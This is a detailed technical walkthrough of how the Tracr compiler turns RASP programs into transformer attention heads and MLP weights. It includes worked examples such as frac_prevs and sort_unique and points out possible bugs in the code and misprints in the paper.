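At 10 the errors already look small, but they can still matter if a later layer looks up the result in a list of exact values, and they can add up over several layers. At 100 the exponentials could overflow, because exp(100) is about 3 × 10⁴³ and the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3 × 10³⁸. The softmax code avoids this by subtracting the row's highest score from every score before taking exponentials. The weights don't change, because they depend only on the differences between scores, which is also why equal scores gave equal weights in the empty row.

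### What the head copies

W_QK now gives position i a weight of almost exactly S_ij / (sum over j of S_ij) on position j. Aggregate multiplies the values v_j by these same weights and sums the products, so W_OV only has to copy v_j from one part of the residual stream to another.

In `frac_prevs`, W_OV has a single nonzero entry, a 1 in the row for `is_x` and the column for `frac_prevs`. So x_j W_OV has the value of `is_x` at position j in the `frac_prevs` dimension and zeros elsewhere. The head sums these vectors, weighted by attention. At the "a", it computes 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 0 = 1/2. At the last "x", it attends equally to all four tokens and computes 1/4 · (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) = 1/2.

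When a selector row is empty, the head attends to BOS, which supplies the default value. The `tokens:bos` row of W_OV sets the head's output in this case. In compiled programs that row is all zeros, so `prev_x` is 0 at the first position. The code for a single head supports other defaults, and its tests try values from −3 to 2, but the compiler accepts only 0 for a numerical aggregate.

A numerical s-op has one dimension, and a weighted average of numbers is a number, so the head can average any values. One test checks that the average of the numbers 1 to 5 is 3. The compiler restricts the values to 0s and 1s only because of its rules for value sets.

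A categorical s-op has one dimension per value, so W_OV needs a 1 for each of them. In the program

```
prev = aggregate(before, tokens)
```

W_OV maps `tokens:a` to `prev:a`, `tokens:b` to `prev:b`, and likewise for "c" and "x", so it acts as an identity matrix between two subspaces of the same size. In "xacx", each position after the first attends to one token and receives a copy of that token's one-hot vector. The first position attends to BOS and receives zeros in all four dimensions, which is how a categorical variable encodes a missing value. The result is [None, x, a, c].

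If a selector picks an "x" and an "a" together, the head writes 1/2 into both of their dimensions, which is not a valid code. If a later selector uses the s-op as its key and looks for "x", the position scores 100 · 1/2 = 50, instead of the 100 of a selected position or the 0 of an unselected one. This ties with BOS, so if no other position matches, the later head splits its attention equally between that position and BOS.

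Lindner and colleagues give the rule that a head may copy categorical values only if it never attends to more than one token. This is slightly stricter than necessary, because averaging identical one-hot vectors gives the same vector. For example, `aggregate(select(tokens, tokens, ==), tokens)` correctly returns every token unchanged, even though each "x" in "xacx" attends to both "x"s. Copying fails when the selected values differ, and since this can depend on the input, the compiler can't rule it out in advance.

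Missing values, by contrast, cause no ambiguity in later heads. If an s-op such as `prev` is the query, the zeros at its first position give every token a score of 0, so the head attends to BOS and again returns the default. If the s-op is the key, its first position scores 0 for every query, so no selector can pick it, even one whose predicate is always true.

### Causal attention

Each head can attend to the whole input unless the causal option is set. With that option, the transformer applies a mask before softmax that replaces the score of every later position with −10³⁰, so those positions get effectively no weight. In the current code, the compiler builds the same blocks either way and passes the setting to the transformer that runs them. Every position can still attend to the BOS token because it comes first, so the default for empty rows still works.

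The mask changes what a RASP program means. Every selector in the program, whatever its predicate, now has the entries

```
S_ij = p(k_j, q_i)   if j ≤ i
S_ij = 0             if j > i
```

Programs whose selectors never pick a later position are unaffected, while others compute a different result. The results for "xacx" are below, where `next` is the program `aggregate(select(indices, indices + 1, ==), tokens)`.

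| Program | Full attention | Causal attention |
|---|---|---|
| `frac_prevs` | [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2] | [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2] |
| `prev` | [None, x, a, c] | [None, x, a, c] |
| `length` | [4, 4, 4, 4] | [1, 2, 3, 4] |
| `next` | [a, c, x, None] | [None, None, None, None] |
| reverse | [x, c, a, x] | [x, x, x, x] |

In `next`, each position selects only the one after it. The mask removes that position and leaves the row empty, so the head attends to BOS instead. The reverse program fails less obviously, because it computes the opposite position as `length - indices - 1`, and under the mask `length` counts only the tokens up to the current one. At index i, `length` is i + 1, so the opposite position is always (i + 1) − i − 1 = 0, and every position copies the first token.

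No rewrite can make reversal work under causal attention, because its first output is the last input token, which the first position can't attend to. The compiler raises no error for the programs in the table whose results change under the causal mask. But Tracr's version of RASP has a causal evaluation mode that applies this mask to every selector, so the programmer can see the changed outputs by running the program in that mode before compiling it.

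## Elementwise operations and counting as MLPs

Attention heads only copy and average existing values, so Tracr computes new ones with MLPs of the form ReLU(x W_1) W_2. The entries of ReLU(x W_1) are the MLP's *hidden units*. W_1 determines which weighted sum of the residual stream's entries each hidden unit receives, and W_2 determines how the MLP combines the hidden units into the output it adds back to the stream. The compiler gives each operation as many hidden units as it needs.

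The encodings of the inputs and the output determine which kind of MLP an operation gets.

| Operation | Input | Output | Method | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | categorical | categorical | lookup table | one per output value |
| SequenceMap | two categorical s-ops | categorical | lookup table over pairs | one per pair of input values |
| Map | numerical | either encoding | steps between input values | about two per input value |
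| weighted sum | two numerical s-ops | numerical | addition | a few |
| Map | categorical | numerical | list of numbers | one |

### Lookup tables

For a Map from one categorical s-op to another, the compiler applies the function to every value in the input's value set and stores the results in W_1. The row for a value v contains a 1 in the column for f(v) and zeros elsewhere. With a maximum length of five, the Map `indices % 2`, which gives the remainder after division by 2, has this table:

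```
              remainder 0   remainder 1
indices:0          1             0
indices:1          0             1
indices:2          1             0
indices:3          0             1
indices:4          1             0
```

At index 3, the only 1 among the index dimensions is in `indices:3`, so multiplying by W_1 selects its fourth row, [0, 1], the one-hot code for the remainder 1. ReLU leaves zeros and ones unchanged, and W_2 copies the result into the output's dimensions. The function's complexity doesn't matter because the compiler has already evaluated it, so a Map that tests whether an index is prime would need a table of the same size.

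The BOS position has zeros in all the index dimensions, so the MLP writes only zeros there. A missing value stays missing because it is also all zeros, so a program can't use this kind of Map to replace "None" with a default.

With two inputs, a table that has one row for each value is no longer enough. The rows for the two values would add up, and the sum of a term for the first value and a term for the second can't represent every function. For example, it can't represent whether the two values are equal. The compiler therefore creates a hidden unit for every pair of values:

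```
h_ij = ReLU(x_i + y_j − 1)
```

Here x_i is 1 if the first s-op has its i-th value and 0 otherwise, and y_j does the same for the second s-op. The −1 comes from the dimension `one`. The hidden unit h_ij computes the logical "and" of x_i and y_j. If both are 1, h_ij is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one is, h_ij is 0, and if neither is, ReLU turns −1 into 0. Exactly one hidden unit is active at each position, and its row in W_2 has a 1 in the column for the result f(i, j).

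In the reverse program, the SequenceMap that computes `length - indices - 1` has 6 · 5 = 30 hidden units for a maximum length of five. On "xacx", the position with index 1 activates the unit for length 4 and index 1, whose row in W_2 points to the result 2. Half of the 30 units never activate because they represent pairs where the index is at least as large as the length. With a maximum length of 100, the same line of code needs 10,100 hidden units.

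This construction also writes nothing at the BOS position, where both inputs are empty and every hidden unit is ReLU(−1) = 0. If only one input is empty, the sum inside the ReLU is at most 0, so the result is empty too.

The function that builds this MLP requires its two inputs to have separate dimensions. If they are the same s-op, it raises an error with a recommendation to use a Map instead. A Map is smaller because it needs no units for pairs. For functions of more than two s-ops, Lindner and colleagues suggest nesting SequenceMaps. With three s-ops of four values each, the first SequenceMap could store the 16 pairs of the first two, and the second would combine these pairs with the third s-op, using 64 hidden units.

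### Steps between numerical values

A numerical s-op occupies a single dimension, so the MLP has no separate row for each value. Lindner and colleagues instead have the first layer sort the input into buckets around its known possible values and the second layer assign an output to each bucket. A ReLU network is continuous, so it can't jump from one output to another at a single point, but it can make the change in the gap between two neighbouring values, where no input should fall.

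Two hidden units are enough for such a step:

```
step_t(x) = ReLU(c·(x − t) + 1) − ReLU(c·(x − t))

x ≤ t − 1/c           both terms are 0, so the step is 0
t − 1/c < x < t       only the first term is positive, and the step rises from 0 to 1
x ≥ t                 the terms differ by exactly 1, so the step is 1
```

The threshold t sets the step's position, and c sets its steepness. *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (2024) similarly uses the scaled difference of two ReLUs to extract digits from a decimal number. The scaling factor there is 10^(N+1), so the step becomes ten times steeper each time N increases by one.

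Suppose that the input can take the values v_1 < v_2 < ... < v_m. If each threshold t_k lies halfway between v_k and v_(k+1), the MLP can compute any function f on these values as

```
output = f(v_1) + sum over k from 1 to m − 1 of (f(v_(k+1)) − f(v_k)) · step_(t_k)(x)
```

A hidden unit that copies `one` supplies the constant f(v_1), the result for the smallest value. Each threshold below x then adds the difference between one result and the next, so the total is f(x).

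One of DeepMind's tests squares a number from the set {−2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3}. The results in order are 4, 1, 0, 1, 4 and 9, so the formula becomes

```
output = 4 − 3·step_(−1.5) − step_(−0.5) + step_(0.5) + 3·step_(1.5) + 5·step_(2.5)
```

For x = 2, the first four steps are 1 and the last is 0, which gives 4 − 3 − 1 + 1 + 3 = 4. The MLP uses 11 hidden units, two for each of the five thresholds and one for the constant. Results can be negative because the differences are weights in W_2, which comes after the ReLU. Another test checks that the cube of −2 is −8.

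If the output is categorical, the first layer stays the same, but the second has to write a one-hot vector. It starts with a 1 in the dimension for f(v_1). Each step then subtracts 1 from the dimension for the old result and adds 1 to the dimension for the new one:

```
output = e_(f(v_1)) + sum over k of (e_(f(v_(k+1))) − e_(f(v_k))) · step_(t_k)(x)
```

where e_r is the one-hot vector for the result r. If two neighbouring inputs have the same result, the subtraction and the addition cancel.

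Because of these buckets, the incomplete value sets of numerical aggregates can cause errors. Suppose a later Map tests whether `frac_prevs` is greater than 1/2, with a maximum length of five. The unlisted value 2/3 falls below 3/4, the threshold between the last two listed values, 1/2 and 1. The MLP therefore treats it as 1/2 and returns 0 instead of the correct answer, 1.

### The `mlp_exactness` setting

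The step gives exact results only if its sloped part fits between the threshold and the value below it. This distance is half the gap between the neighbouring values, so c must be at least 2 divided by the gap. For whole numbers the gap is 1, so c = 2 is enough. For the listed values of `frac_prevs`, the smallest gap is 0.05, between 1/5 and 1/4, so c must be at least 40.

The compiler's `mlp_exactness` setting, which defaults to 100, controls this accuracy. According to the documentation, larger values give a better approximation in theory, but values that are too large can cause numerical problems because they make the weights large. The recommended range is 1 to 100. The setting doesn't affect the lookup tables for categorical inputs, because they involve no steps.

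The numerical problems arise because a step is the difference between two numbers that grow with c. Once x is well above the threshold t, the two hidden units contain c·(x − t) + 1 and c·(x − t), which differ by 1. With x − t = 1 and c = 100, the computer subtracts 100 from 101 without difficulty. With c = 2,000,000, it subtracts 2,000,000 from 2,000,001. At this size, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1/8 apart, so rounding can make the step visibly different from 1. Above about 17 million, neighbouring numbers are 2 apart, and the format can no longer represent a difference of 1.

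### Weighted sums

Adding two numerical s-ops requires no buckets, but the MLP still has to get negative numbers past ReLU. It can do this by splitting a number into two parts that are never negative:

```
z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z)
```

The two terms are 3 and 0 when z is 3, and 0 and 3 when z is −3, so subtracting the second from the first gives z in both cases. Setting z = a·u + b·v therefore lets two hidden units compute any weighted sum of the s-ops u and v. DeepMind's tests include −2 · 4 − 0.5 · 1 = −8.5 and sums in which both inputs are the same s-op.

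A weighted sum is correct even for values that the compiler didn't list, because the MLP doesn't look them up. In the bracket program, for example, the fractions at the end of "())" are 1/3 for opening and 2/3 for closing brackets. The compiler didn't list 2/3, but the MLP still computes the correct difference of −1/3.

### Negative numbers from categorical inputs

A Map from a categorical to a numerical s-op, such as `is_x` in the running example, has only one output dimension. The code gives it a single hidden unit, and W_1 contains the number f(v) in the row for each value v. For `is_x` this means a 1 for `tokens:x` and a 0 for every other symbol. W_2 then copies the hidden unit to the output. In formulas, the MLP computes

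```
output = ReLU(sum over v of f(v) · x_v)
```

where x_v is 1 for the value at the current position and 0 for all others. The sum is therefore f(v) for that value. However, ReLU comes after the multiplication by f(v), so a negative result turns into zero.

This is based on reading the code. The comment above the function describes a different design, in which the hidden layer copies the input and the output layer applies the lookup table. That design would handle negative numbers correctly, because the hidden units would contain only zeros and ones and the numbers f(v) would be in W_2, but it would need one hidden unit for each input value instead of one in total. The function as written puts the table in the first layer and doesn't check for negative results. Its four test cases all have positive results (2, 4, 1/2 and 1/4), so they wouldn't reveal the problem.

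The code can change the output of programs that assign negative numbers directly to symbols or positions. Suppose a program maps "(" to 1 and ")" to −1 and marks the result as numerical. On the input "())", RASP returns [1, −1, −1], but the compiled MLP returns [1, 0, 0].

Many programs avoid this because they first turn symbols into indicators of 0 and 1. The compiler also rejects programs that average an s-op whose value set contains −1. However, it truncates each value to an integer before comparing it with 0 and 1, so a program that averages the values −1/2 and 1/2 would pass, but the MLP would replace every −1/2 with 0. Negative numbers that arise later, from a weighted sum or from a Map on a numerical s-op, cause no such error.

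A programmer can work around the problem by splitting the function into positive and negative parts. In the bracket example, one Map would mark opening brackets with 1 and another would mark closing brackets with 1. A weighted sum could then subtract the second s-op from the first.

### Counting with selector width

An ordinary aggregate can't count the positions that a selector picks because it divides by their number, so the average of a constant 1 is 1 however many positions are selected. Weiss and colleagues gave a way to count in pure RASP. Lindner and colleagues use a more efficient method that relies on the BOS token, which a RASP program itself can't access.

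The method takes one attention head and one MLP. The head uses the selector's direct attention matrix but always gives the BOS token a score of 1, the same as a selected position. If the selector picks w positions, the head therefore attends to w + 1 positions with almost exactly equal weights. It copies the dimension `tokens:bos`, which is 1 at the BOS position and 0 everywhere else. The weighted average is

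```
x = (1·1 + w·0) / (1 + w) = 1 / (1 + w)
```

and the head writes it into a helper dimension. The more positions the selector picks, the smaller the share that remains for BOS. An empty row causes no difficulty, because the head then attends only to BOS and x is 1.

The MLP reverses this calculation to recover the count:

```
w = 1/x − 1
```

For `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` on "xacx", the head writes [1/3, 1/2, 1/2, 1/3], and the MLP turns these numbers into [2, 1, 1, 2].

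Since 1/x is not a linear function, the MLP uses the steps described above. The compiler knows that w lies between 0 and the maximum length, so it can list every possible x. For a maximum length of five, these are 1/6, 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, which stand for the counts 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each threshold below x lowers the count by one:

```
w = 5 − step_(0.183) − step_(0.225) − step_(0.292) − step_(0.417) − step_(0.75)
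```

At x = 1/3, the first three steps are 1, so the result is 2. The compiler rounds 1/x − 1 to the nearest whole number when it prepares the outputs. Otherwise, a floating-point error could produce a value such as 2.0000000001, which would not match the categorical dimension for 2.

### Cleaning the BOS position

The head and the MLP also run at the BOS position. There the head attends only to BOS and writes x = 1 into the helper dimension, which the MLP maps to a count of zero. If the count is numerical, the MLP adds 0, but if the count is categorical, the MLP writes a 1 into the dimension for zero. Later heads rely on the BOS position containing only the 1s in `tokens:bos` and `one`, so the block has to remove what the head and the MLP wrote there.

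It does so with a second MLP, whose only hidden unit copies `tokens:bos` and so is 1 at the BOS position and 0 elsewhere. The unit's weights in W_2 are −1 for the helper dimension and, if the output is categorical, −1 for the dimension that represents a count of zero. The compiler places this unit next to the hidden units of the counting MLP, so counting and cleaning happen in the same layer. The steps for `length` on "xacx" are as follows.

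| Position | Head writes | Counting MLP writes | Cleaning MLP writes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 1 in the helper dimension | 1 in `length:0` | −1 in both | 0 in both |
| every other position | 1/5 in the helper dimension | 1 in `length:4` | nothing | length 4, with 1/5 left in the helper dimension |

Without this step, a later selector that uses `length` as its key and accepts the value 0 could pick the BOS token. BOS would then score 150, its usual 50 plus 100 from the selector. This exceeds the 100 of a correctly selected position, so the head would return the default value.

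The same problem could arise with a Map from a numerical to a categorical s-op. A numerical s-op is normally 0 at the BOS position, so the step formula writes the one-hot code for the value nearest to 0 there. The implementation of selector width adds the cleaning unit itself, which suggests that the general MLP for numerical inputs doesn't clean the BOS position. If nothing else in the compiler removes this one-hot code, a later selector that uses such an s-op as its key could fail in the same way.

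### Why longer inputs need steeper steps

Large counts are harder to recover than small ones because the corresponding values of x lie closer together. The gap between the values for w − 1 and w is

```
1/w − 1/(w + 1) = 1 / (w·(w + 1))
```

which shrinks roughly with the square of w. Between counts of 0 and 1, x falls from 1 to 1/2. Between counts of 99 and 100, it falls from 0.01 to about 0.0099. Since the steepness c must be at least 2 divided by the gap, it must satisfy

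```
c ≥ 2·w·(w + 1)
```

The following table gives the required steepness for several counts. Its last column shows the result of the step formula if c is 100 at every threshold.

| Count w | x | Gap to the value for w − 1 | Required c | Result with c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/6 | 1/30 | 60 | 5 |
| 6 | 1/7 | 1/42 | 84 | 6 |
| 7 | 1/8 | 1/56 | 112 | 6.89 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 1/110 | 220 | 9.45 |
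| 20 | 1/21 | 1/420 | 840 | 18.09 |
| 100 | 1/101 | 1/10,100 | 20,200 | 68.82 |

For a count of 7, the last step has risen to 0.11 when it should be 0. For a count of 20, four steps overlap, and the result is nearly 2 too low. In a categorical output, the same error splits the 1 between neighbouring dimensions. At a count of 7, the dimension for 7 gets 0.89 and the one for 6 gets 0.11, so the largest entry is still correct. At a count of 10, the dimension for 9 gets 0.55 and the one for 10 gets 0.45, so the largest entry is wrong.

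These numbers assume that Tracr uses the step formula above with c equal to 100. The selector-width function passes a single large number to its MLP. The default is 100, and a comment in the code notes that a larger number makes the MLP more accurate. DeepMind's tests run the function on at most five tokens, where a steepness of 100 is enough. Another test builds the block for 20 and 50 tokens but never runs it on an input. It checks only that rounding errors don't cause a mismatch in the list of outputs.

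Anyone who compiles a program that uses selector width for longer inputs should therefore compare its output with the RASP program's and, if necessary, raise `mlp_exactness`. For 20 tokens, the table requires a value of 840, which is above the recommended range but far too small to cause serious rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. For 1,000 tokens, it requires about two million, and at that size the values a hidden unit can represent are 1/8 apart.

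Rearranging the ReLUs wouldn't remove the need for large weights. The function 1/x has a slope of −1/x², which is −(1 + w)² at the value for a count of w, so any MLP that computes it must be very sensitive to small changes in x. A sufficiently large c is enough for a fixed maximum length, but no single value works for every length. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) covers inputs of any length and therefore allows MLPs to use the Heaviside function as well as ReLU. The Heaviside function jumps from 0 to 1, so it can apply a threshold exactly, however close the neighbouring values are. Real transformers generally don't include it, although ReLU can approximate it as closely as needed.

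## Assigning layers and assembling the weights, with two full runs

Every s-op the program computes now has a block, which is an attention head, an MLP, or, for selector width, a head followed by an MLP. The compiler must then choose a layer for each block. The transformer's layers alternate (Attn 1, MLP 1, Attn 2, MLP 2 and so on), and a block can read only what earlier layers have written to the residual stream.

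### Levels and layers

The compiler first calculates each node's *depth*, the length of the longest path to it from `tokens` or `indices`. Selectors don't add to the length, because they become part of a head. In `frac_prevs`, the path from `tokens` through `is_x` to the output has length 2, and the path from `indices` through `prevs` has length 1. The output's depth is therefore 2, and the depth of `is_x` is 1.

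All blocks with the same depth form a level. Depending on their type, blocks on level 1 go into Attn 1 or MLP 1, blocks on level 2 go into Attn 2 or MLP 2, and so on. A selector width uses both layers of its level. This allocation is always correct because a node is at least one level deeper than each of its inputs, so the inputs are ready when its block runs.

It can waste layers, however. The bracket program `pair_balance`, which subtracts the fraction of closing brackets so far from the fraction of opening ones, has three levels:

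| Level | Blocks |
|---|---|
| 1 | two MLPs, which mark the opening and the closing brackets |
| 2 | two heads, which calculate the two fractions |
| 3 | one MLP, which subtracts one fraction from the other |

Three levels would need six layers, but the subtraction can run in MLP 2, directly after the heads in Attn 2. The compiler therefore merges two consecutive levels if the first contains only attention heads and the second contains only MLPs, and it moves all later levels up by one. This leaves `pair_balance` with four layers, the same number as `frac_prevs`. The compiler doesn't merge an MLP level with an attention level after it, because attention comes first within each level.

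The rule looks only at whole levels, so it doesn't always find the smallest model. Consider a program that contains these three lines, where k and q stand for the key and query values:

```
prev    = aggregate(select(indices, indices, k == q - 1), tokens)    head, level 1
is_x    = (tokens == "x")                                            MLP,  level 1
after_a = (prev == "a")                                              MLP,  level 2
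```

The MLP for `after_a` could run in MLP 1, right after the head for `prev`. But level 1 also contains the MLP for `is_x`, so it isn't purely attention and the rule doesn't apply. The compiler therefore puts `after_a` in MLP 2. Any steps that depend on it may also move to later layers, and the model can end up two layers longer than necessary. According to a comment in the code, such cases are easy to find.

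Lindner and colleagues describe finding the smallest model as a combinatorial optimisation problem and suggest a constraint solver as an improvement. If only the number of layers mattered, the compiler could simply go through the nodes in order of dependency and put each block into the first layer of the right type after all its inputs. No block would be delayed for lack of space, because a layer can hold any number of heads or hidden units. Finding the smallest model is harder because the layer with the most heads sets the number of heads for every layer, so moving a head to a later layer could sometimes save weights.

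### Layers that do nothing

`frac_prevs` needs only one MLP followed by one attention head. The transformer starts with attention and ends with an MLP, so the compiled model has four layers. The first and last are *no-ops*, which leave the residual stream unchanged.

No-ops also appear in the middle of a model when one MLP needs the result of another. In the reverse program, MLP 1 finishes calculating `length`, and MLP 2 uses it to calculate the opposite position. Attn 2, the layer between them, is a no-op.

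A layer adds its output to the residual stream, so zero weights make it a no-op. An attention layer with all-zero weights still has an attention pattern. Its scores are all equal, so it attends equally to every position, but it copies nothing. It therefore helps to check which layers are no-ops before interpreting plots of a compiled model's attention patterns.

### From blocks to weight matrices

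The compiler next combines the blocks that share a layer. Parallel heads become the heads of one attention layer, which adds up their outputs. For two parallel MLPs A and B, it places the first matrices side by side and stacks the second ones:

```
W_1 = [ W_1(A)  W_1(B) ]        W_2 = [ W_2(A) ]
                                      [ W_2(B) ]
```

ReLU acts on each hidden unit separately, so the combined MLP outputs the sum of what the two original MLPs output. It has as many hidden units as the two original MLPs together.

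Craft matches hidden units by name, so this works only if the two MLPs use different names. On a reading of the code, the unit that cleans the BOS position after a selector width breaks this rule, because it has the same name in every such block. When two selector widths share a layer, Craft merges their cleaning units into one. The merged unit receives its input twice, so it contains 2 instead of 1 and subtracts twice as much as it should. If the counts are categorical, this leaves the BOS position with −1 in each count's dimension for zero.

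This causes an error only when a later selector uses one of the counts as its key and accepts the value 0, but no token matches. BOS then scores 50 − 100 = −50, which is below the unselected tokens' score of 0, so the head averages over all the tokens instead of returning the default value.

After combining the blocks, Tracr splits W_QK and W_OV for each head into the usual query, key, value and output matrices. Many splits give the right products, and in a simple one W_K only copies the dimensions that the head uses as keys. The head in `frac_prevs` has six key dimensions (the five indices and `tokens:bos`), so W_K is a 14 × 6 matrix of zeros and ones. W_Q contains the six corresponding columns of W_QK, multiplied by √6 to cancel the attention code's division by √d_k. The query vector contains the score for each possible key value, and its dot product with a one-hot key vector selects the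 score for that key's value.

Lindner and colleagues split the matrices by hand and note that matrix factorisation could give more efficient results. The head for `length` is an extreme example, since the simple split needs query and key vectors of length 1,001 for a vocabulary of 1,000 symbols. All entries between ordinary tokens are equal, so W_QK has rank 2 including the entry for BOS, and vectors of length 2 would be enough.

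The blocks also determine the size of the transformer:

| Property | Determined by |
|---|---|
| number of layers | two for each level that remains after merging |
| width of the residual stream | the total size of all subspaces |
| heads in each attention layer | the layer that needs the most heads |
| hidden units in each MLP | the layer that needs the most hidden units |
| length of query and key vectors | the head that needs the longest vectors |

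The last three are maxima because the transformer has only one setting for each, shared by all layers. Smaller layers therefore need padding, and zeros are enough.

Tracr loads the matrices into a standard decoder-only transformer in Haiku, with ReLU activations and no layer normalisation. Layer normalisation would interfere with the construction because it rescales each vector according to all its entries. The constant in `one`, for example, would then depend on the other variables in the stream.

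The embedding at the start of the model writes the one-hot codes for tokens and positions. The unembedding reads only the subspace of the output s-op. It returns a numerical output directly, and for a categorical output it returns the value whose dimension contains the largest number. Lindner and colleagues explain in the code's README that users can also inspect the residual stream, the layer outputs and the attention scores.

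### A full run of `frac_prevs`

For the input "xacx" with a BOS token, the residual stream has 14 dimensions at each of its 5 positions. Only the dimensions `is_x` and `frac_prevs` change during the run. The table below shows their values at each position after each layer.

| After | `is_x` | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|
| embedding | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Attn 1 (no-op) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
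| MLP 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Attn 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| MLP 2 (no-op) | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

MLP 1 adds 1 to `is_x` at the two positions with an "x".

Attn 2 then averages `is_x` over the selected positions. Apart from the negligible errors calculated earlier, its attention weights are

```
          BOS     x     a     c     x
BOS        1      0     0     0     0
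x          0      1     0     0     0
a          0     1/2   1/2    0     0
c          0     1/3   1/3   1/3    0
x          0     1/4   1/4   1/4   1/4
```

The BOS position attends to itself and copies a 0. The unembedding reads the `frac_prevs` dimension, and the output at the other positions is [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2], the same as the RASP program's.

Only 6 of the 70 numbers in the stream change between the embedding and the output. The other 64 are either copies of the input or unused zeros.

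### A full run of `sort_unique`

The second program, `sort_unique`, sorts a sequence of different numbers. A conventional sorting algorithm compares and swaps numbers in a loop, but a RASP program processes all positions at once. It can use the fact that a number's place in the sorted sequence equals the count of smaller numbers:

```
smaller    = select(tokens, tokens, <)          marks the smaller tokens
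target_pos = selector_width(smaller)            counts them
places     = select(target_pos, indices, ==)    matches each token to its place
sort       = aggregate(places, tokens)          copies it there
```

The selector width is on level 1 and occupies Attn 1 and MLP 1. The final aggregate is on level 2, so it runs in Attn 2, and MLP 2 is a no-op. With the vocabulary {2, 5, 7} and a maximum length of three, the residual stream has 17 dimensions. Five hold the tokens, including BOS and padding, three hold the indices, and one is the `one` dimension. Of the other eight, four hold `target_pos`, one is the helper dimension for selector width, and three hold the sorted output.

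Suppose the input is [7, 2, 5]. The head in Attn 1 attends to all smaller tokens and always to BOS, with the following scores:

```
          BOS     7     2     5
BOS       100     0     0     0
7         100     0    100   100
2         100     0     0     0
5         100     0    100    0
```

The 7 attends to BOS and two smaller tokens, so BOS gets a weight of 1/3. The 2 attends only to BOS, which gets a weight of 1. The 5 attends to BOS and one smaller token, so BOS gets 1/2. The head writes these weights into the helper dimension. MLP 1 turns them into the counts 2, 0 and 1, which it stores in `target_pos` as one-hot codes. It also removes what the block wrote at the BOS position.

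In Attn 2, `target_pos` supplies the keys and `indices` supplies the queries. Each position therefore looks for the token that belongs there:

```
              BOS     7     2     5
BOS            50     0     0     0
index 0        50     0    100    0
index 1        50     0     0    100
index 2        50    100    0     0
```

The position with index 0 attends to the 2, whose target position is 0. Index 1 attends to the 5, and index 2 attends to the 7. The head copies these tokens into the `sort` dimensions. The following table gives the contents of each variable that changes. A dash means that all the variable's dimensions are 0.

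| Layer | Variable | BOS | 7 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn 1 | helper dimension | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| MLP 1 | helper dimension | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| MLP 1 | `target_pos` | – | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attn 2 | `sort` | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The output is [2, 5, 7]. The original tokens are still in the stream, so the first position after BOS now contains both a 7, in `tokens`, and a 2, in `sort`.

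### The comparison in the printed program

Lindner and colleagues print the program with `<=` in its first line, where the version above has `<`. With `<=`, every number also counts itself, so the target positions for [7, 2, 5] are [3, 1, 2]. RASP's indices start at 0, so each target is one too high. The 2 moves to index 1, the 5 moves to index 2, and the 7 is dropped because no position has index 3. No token has the target position 0, so the RASP result is [None, 2, 5].

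Part of this error would not be visible in the compiled model's output. The model's head would attend to BOS at index 0 and leave the output dimensions there almost exactly zero. The unembedding still picks the largest of them, so the model would return some ordinary symbol instead of "None". DeepMind's integration tests therefore skip every position where the expected output is "None".

The `<=` is probably a misprint, since Lindner and colleagues describe the count in their text as the number of smaller elements. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024), which presents 121 RASP programs with compiled models, includes a version of the function that uses the strict comparison `<`.

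### Sorting with duplicates

If the input contains duplicates, `sort_unique` leaves gaps. For [5, 5, 2], the target positions are [1, 1, 0], so no token moves to index 2. Weiss and colleagues handle duplicates with a selector that joins two conditions with "or", which Tracr doesn't support. The Tracr program `sort` instead makes the numbers different before it compares them. In Thurnherr and Scheurer's listing, it adds a small multiple of the index to each sorting key:

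```
new key = key + min_key · index / max_seq_len
```

With `min_key` set to 1 and a maximum length of three, the keys for [5, 5, 2] become 5, 5.33 and 2.67. The target positions are then [1, 2, 0], and the output is [2, 5, 5]. Equal keys keep their original order because a larger amount is added to the later one.

The formula for this step in Lindner and colleagues' appendix, `(keys + indices + min_key) / context_length`, would not work because it adds the full index to each key, which would make the keys [3, 2, 1] all equal. Their caption describes adding a small multiple of the indices, which agrees with the other listing.

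The additions must also stay smaller than the gap between different keys. Setting `min_key` to the smallest key, as its name suggests, can make them too large. Suppose the keys are 5 and 6, `min_key` is 5 and the maximum length is five. A 6 at index 0 stays at 6, while a 5 at index 2 becomes 7, so the program puts them in the wrong order. For whole numbers, a `min_key` of 1 is always safe.

The extra step is a SequenceMap on level 1, which moves the rest of the program one level later. It also makes the residual stream much wider, because the new keys can take |V| · L values for a vocabulary of |V| numbers and a maximum length of L. For ten numbers and ten positions, the width increases from 45 to 145. The table below compares the programs so far.

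| Program | Layers | No-ops | Heads per attention layer | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `frac_prevs` | 4 | Attn 1, MLP 2 | 1 | \|V\| + L + 5 |
| `pair_balance` | 4 | Attn 1 | 2 | \|V\| + L + 8 |
| `sort_unique` | 4 | MLP 2 | 1 | 2\|V\| + 2L + 5 |
| `sort` | 6 | Attn 1, MLP 3 | 1 | 2\|V\| + 2L + \|V\|·L + 5 |

### Checking brackets

The largest example from Lindner and colleagues, `dyck-2`, checks whether a string with the bracket types "()" and "{}" is balanced. It computes `pair_balance` for each type and accepts the string if neither balance is ever negative and both are zero at the end.

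For the first condition, the program marks every position where a balance is negative and averages the marks over the whole sequence. Any result above zero means a bracket closes too early. For the second condition, the program tests at each position whether both balances are zero. A selector then matches `indices` against `length - 1` and copies the result from the last position to all others. The "or" and "and" that combine these tests work on two values at the same position, so they are SequenceMaps.

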